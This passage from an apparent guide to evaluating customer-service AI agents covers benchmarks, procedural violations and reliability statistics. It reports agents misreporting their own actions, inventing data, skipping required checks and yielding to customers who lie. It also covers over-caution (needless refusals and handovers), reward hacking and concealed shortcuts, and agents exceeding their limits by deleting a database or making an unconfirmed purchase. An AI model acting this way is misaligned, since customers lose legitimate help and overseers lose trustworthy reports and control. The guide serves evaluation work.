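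A judge also needs access to the shop's records. In one test in *PolicyGuard* (2026), a judge model approved a change because the agent had said a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The booking system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low.

### What the public benchmarks measure

*τ²-Bench* compares the final database with the correct one and checks some of what the agent told the customer. Its telecom tasks also give the simulated customer tools of their own, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps it can't perform itself. Three other tests check the agent's procedure more closely.

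SOPBench first appeared as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark runs each task alongside a second system in which code enforces the rules. An agent passes only if it broke no rule, left the database in the right state and made every required check before acting, so an agent that guesses correctly without checking fails. GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks in AgentOrca. The 2026 tests of formal contracts described earlier used tasks from the later version.

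Amazon's *SOP-Bench* is a different benchmark with a confusingly similar name. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) wrote procedures for ten kinds of industrial work, including patient registration and aircraft inspection, and deliberately added redundant detail, ambiguous instructions and tools that the agent didn't need. Two agent designs averaged 27% and 48% on more than 1,800 tasks. Those 2025 results are weak evidence about current models, but a shop could also test an agent on its own procedures as they are really written.

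JourneyBench, the test in *Beyond IVR*, is strict about order. One missing, extra or misplaced tool call reduces a conversation's score to 0, and otherwise the score is the share of correct details in the calls. Some of its 703 conversations withhold information that the agent needs, or make a tool fail. The 2026 results, for the older model GPT-4o, were:

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
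|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks required information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

A test with only cooperative customers and working tools would have found no difference between the two designs.

Newer models do better on the airline tasks. Gemini 3 Pro passed 77% of attempts on a corrected set of tasks, and OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, measured 79.9% for Claude Fable 5 in October 2026. The two tests used different set-ups, so the small gap is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

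The answer keys have faults too. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test, 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems such as wrong answers or contradictory policies. Sierra, the company behind the test, released a successor called τ³-bench in March 2026, with corrected tasks and new voice tests. Sierra found that identity checks were the main bottleneck in the voice tests, because an agent that mishears a name or an email address then fails at everything that depends on it. Anyone who trains an agent on benchmark tasks should read them first, since the agent will learn through reinforcement learning whatever a faulty answer key rewards.

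### The right result by a forbidden route

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a judge model to examine how agents had succeeded on τ-bench, applying six checks to each successful conversation. Four concerned integrity: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it reported data truthfully, and whether it had done what it claimed. The other two were whether it respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered their questions. A success counted only if the agent passed all six checks.

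| Agent and domain | Passed | Passed with no violation | Passed four times in a row | Four in a row with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

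Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation. In retail, Mistral looked better than Kimi when violations were ignored but worse when they were counted. The faults also differed between models. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would make a change but never made the tool call, while Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents in this study, so it could have judged its own runs too leniently. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed violations in about 94% to 95% of them. False alarms were therefore uncommon, but leniency would lead to missed violations, which they did not check in the same way. They also found that agents sometimes passed by accident because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry out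 the action.

An agent can violate a procedure and still reach the correct result by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels the flight without checking when it was booked. The customer is telling the truth, so the final database is correct, but the agent would also have cancelled the flight for a customer who lied.

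To find such cases, they generated code that checks whether each proposed change is allowed, and noted which facts the code looked up. They then searched the log for an earlier lookup that had given the agent the same facts. If there was none, the agent had acted without knowing whether the change was allowed. Across six models, 8% to 17% of the runs that included a change reached the right result this way. The agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available. Models with fewer open violations did not have noticeably fewer lucky successes, so one rate can't be used in place of the other.

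The detector also needed testing. A person read about 400 runs and found lucky successes in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same cases, but code written by GPT-5.1 Codex reported 17% to 20%, and more than half of its flags were wrong. A shop that skipped this step could have penalised its agent for omitting lookups it had made.

Benchmarks miss more procedural errors when the procedures are long. Kang and colleagues had two people independently list the steps each telecom task required and their order. Only 35% of the GPT 5.4 runs that passed the benchmark met every requirement.

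Such percentages depend heavily on which rules are counted. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score. But the most common violation by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which would rarely do harm. Another model, o4-mini, never did this, but in seven cases it changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. A shop should therefore rank its rules by severity before counting violations. The method used in the paper costs about two cents per conversation, which is cheap enough to check every one, as long as someone separates the serious violations from the minor ones.

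An audit is needed because error messages miss many failures. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a low-cost agent on the airline tasks and found that 78% of its failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. Steps also need to be checked together, because an agent can break a rule through several steps that are each permitted. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) includes cumulative sums as one type of this violation. For example, if refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, three refunds of $200 on the same order would each pass the check even though they total $600.

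### Success on repeated runs

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed on four tries in a row only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), if the tries are independent. They seldom are, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always passed seven tasks in ten and always failed the other three would score 70% on both measures. For GPT 5.4, Kang and colleagues measured:

| Domain | One try | Four in a row, if tries were independent | Four in a row, measured |
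|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 17% | 46% |
| Retail | 80% | 41% | 60% |
| Telecom | 38% | 2% | 19% |

The measured figures are much higher than they would be if failures were independent, so the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A team can use more GRPO on tasks the agent sometimes passes, but tasks it always fails usually need demonstrations, partial credit or a corrected answer key.

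In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful tries. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

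One evaluation method leaves violations out of its overall average, because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time and behaves well otherwise would still get a good average. Its separate safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of conversations and one with high-severity violations in 1% both score 0.99, so a shop should report high-severity violations separately.

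### How many conversations it takes

If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 4.9% for 300 conversations. Finding no violations in 300 conversations therefore puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. With only 75 conversations, the limit is about 4%. When a test finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations.

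One violation doesn't prove that the violation rate is too high, but after seeing one, the shop needs a larger sample to show that the rate is low enough.

| Violations found | Conversations needed to put the rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The team has to set the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding conversations until the result looks acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

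The conversations also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 conversations come from 75 tasks with four tries each. If the agent behaves the same way on every try at a task, the test contains only 75 separate observations, and the limit is 4% again. Running a small benchmark many times measures reliability on those tasks but can't replace testing on a wider range of tasks.

The tests must also include enough conversations where the rule applies. If 5% of customers pay by gift card, 300 random conversations include about 15 of them. Even if the agent breaks the gift-card rule in none of those 15, it could still be breaking it in up to 18% of the cases where it applies. A shop should therefore test sensitive requests separately, and use more of them than a random sample would contain. The tests should also include customers who lie or insist. Kang and colleagues found that simulated customers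 who made false claims to get forbidden changes succeeded in 20% of their attempts against GPT 5.4, even with the policy in its prompt.

All these limits apply only to violations the grader detects. If it misses half of all violations, a test of 300 in which it finds none puts the true rate below about 2%.

### From a failure back to its cause

When the test finds a failure, the team can write a copy of the conversation that corrects only the fault, then score both versions with the training reward. In the corrected tablet conversation, for example, the agent explains the gift-card rule from the start instead of first promising a refund to the Mastercard. A reward based on the final database gives both versions full marks, so training on it would not favour the better one.

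If the corrected copy doesn't score higher than the original, the team should compare the two versions on each signal separately. If no signal differs, either no grader checks for the fault or the grader that should catch it fails to detect it. If a signal does differ, the problem is in the weights, the gate or the size of the penalty.

If the corrected copy does score clearly higher, the reward ranks the behaviour correctly and the failure has another cause. The situation may have been too rare in training, the model may never have produced the better version, or normalisation may have cancelled the difference in score. The agent may also have lacked a fact it needed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes user-requested actions that look normal but break a rule because of something the agent couldn't see, such as who a recipient really is. More training won't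 help in these cases, so the agent needs access to the fact or other software has to do the check.

Some patterns appear only across many conversations:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One signal reaches its maximum while success falls | That signal is easier to earn than success | Plot every signal separately, then train briefly without the easy one |
| The judge's score rises but people's ratings don't | The agent has learned what this judge likes | Have people compare early and late versions without knowing which is which |
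| Forbidden words disappear but their meaning stays | The grader matches words | Write paraphrases of the forbidden statement and count how many the grader catches |
| The agent refuses, hands over or asks for confirmation too often | Acting carries a penalty and failing to act doesn't, or the grader is too literal | Score requests that it should grant separately, and count handovers and repeated questions |
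| The result is right but a check is missing | Only the result earns a reward | Search the log for the required lookups, then repeat the task with a customer who lies |

The first two occurred in experiments described earlier. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, training favored the easy reward for brevity over correctness. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers improved on the kind of criteria used in training but got worse on the physicians' own criteria. In both cases, a separate measure of quality showed the problem.

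Graders that look for word patterns, like the ones the hotel negotiator's developers add after a leak, are the easiest to satisfy without changing the agent's behaviour. Similarly, penalizing shortcuts that a model admits in its own account of what it is doing can remove the admissions and leave the shortcuts. A team should therefore measure the forbidden act itself, with a grader that was not used for the penalty.

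Excessive caution deserves as much attention as rule-breaking, because most failures on these benchmarks are omissions. Uddin and colleagues found that 70% of their agents' failures were missing actions. In many of these failures, the agent looked up the right records but gave up or handed over to a human when it met a complication, such as a limit on payment methods. In *MANTRA* (2026), skipped tool calls accounted for 76% of 10,895 failed checks. In the customer-service tasks, the forbidden tool that agents used most often was the one that transfers the customer to a human.

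Those agents were following prompts, so a badly designed reward didn't cause their omissions. But training that only discourages breaches would make such omissions more common, much as preference pairs chosen for compliance led the assistant for investment advisers to refuse legitimate requests. An over-literal grader has a similar effect, because an agent trained on its verdicts would learn to pester customers. One judge in *PolicyGuard* blocked a valid booking because the agent hadn't offered travel insurance again, with its cost and benefits, after the customer declined it. In another case, the judge rejected a clear agreement because the customer hadn't used the exact word it required.

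### When an agent oversteps its limits

Even strong models still have trouble staying within set limits. Kang and colleagues tested models four times on each airline task that called for a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 96% of these tasks on all four tries, but GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only 75%. Uddin and colleagues looked at unauthorised actions in airline conversations and found that the agent had often given in after the customer pushed back, making a flight change or cabin downgrade that the policy didn't allow.

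Agents in real use have failed in similar ways. In two 2025 cases that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

A shop can test whether its agent respects its limits by blocking the permitted way to do a task. For example, the refund tool could return an error while another tool, which the agent isn't authorized to use, would still move the money. The team counts how often the agent stops and reports the problem, and how often it looks for a workaround. The test should run on copies of the shop's systems so that a violation does no real harm.
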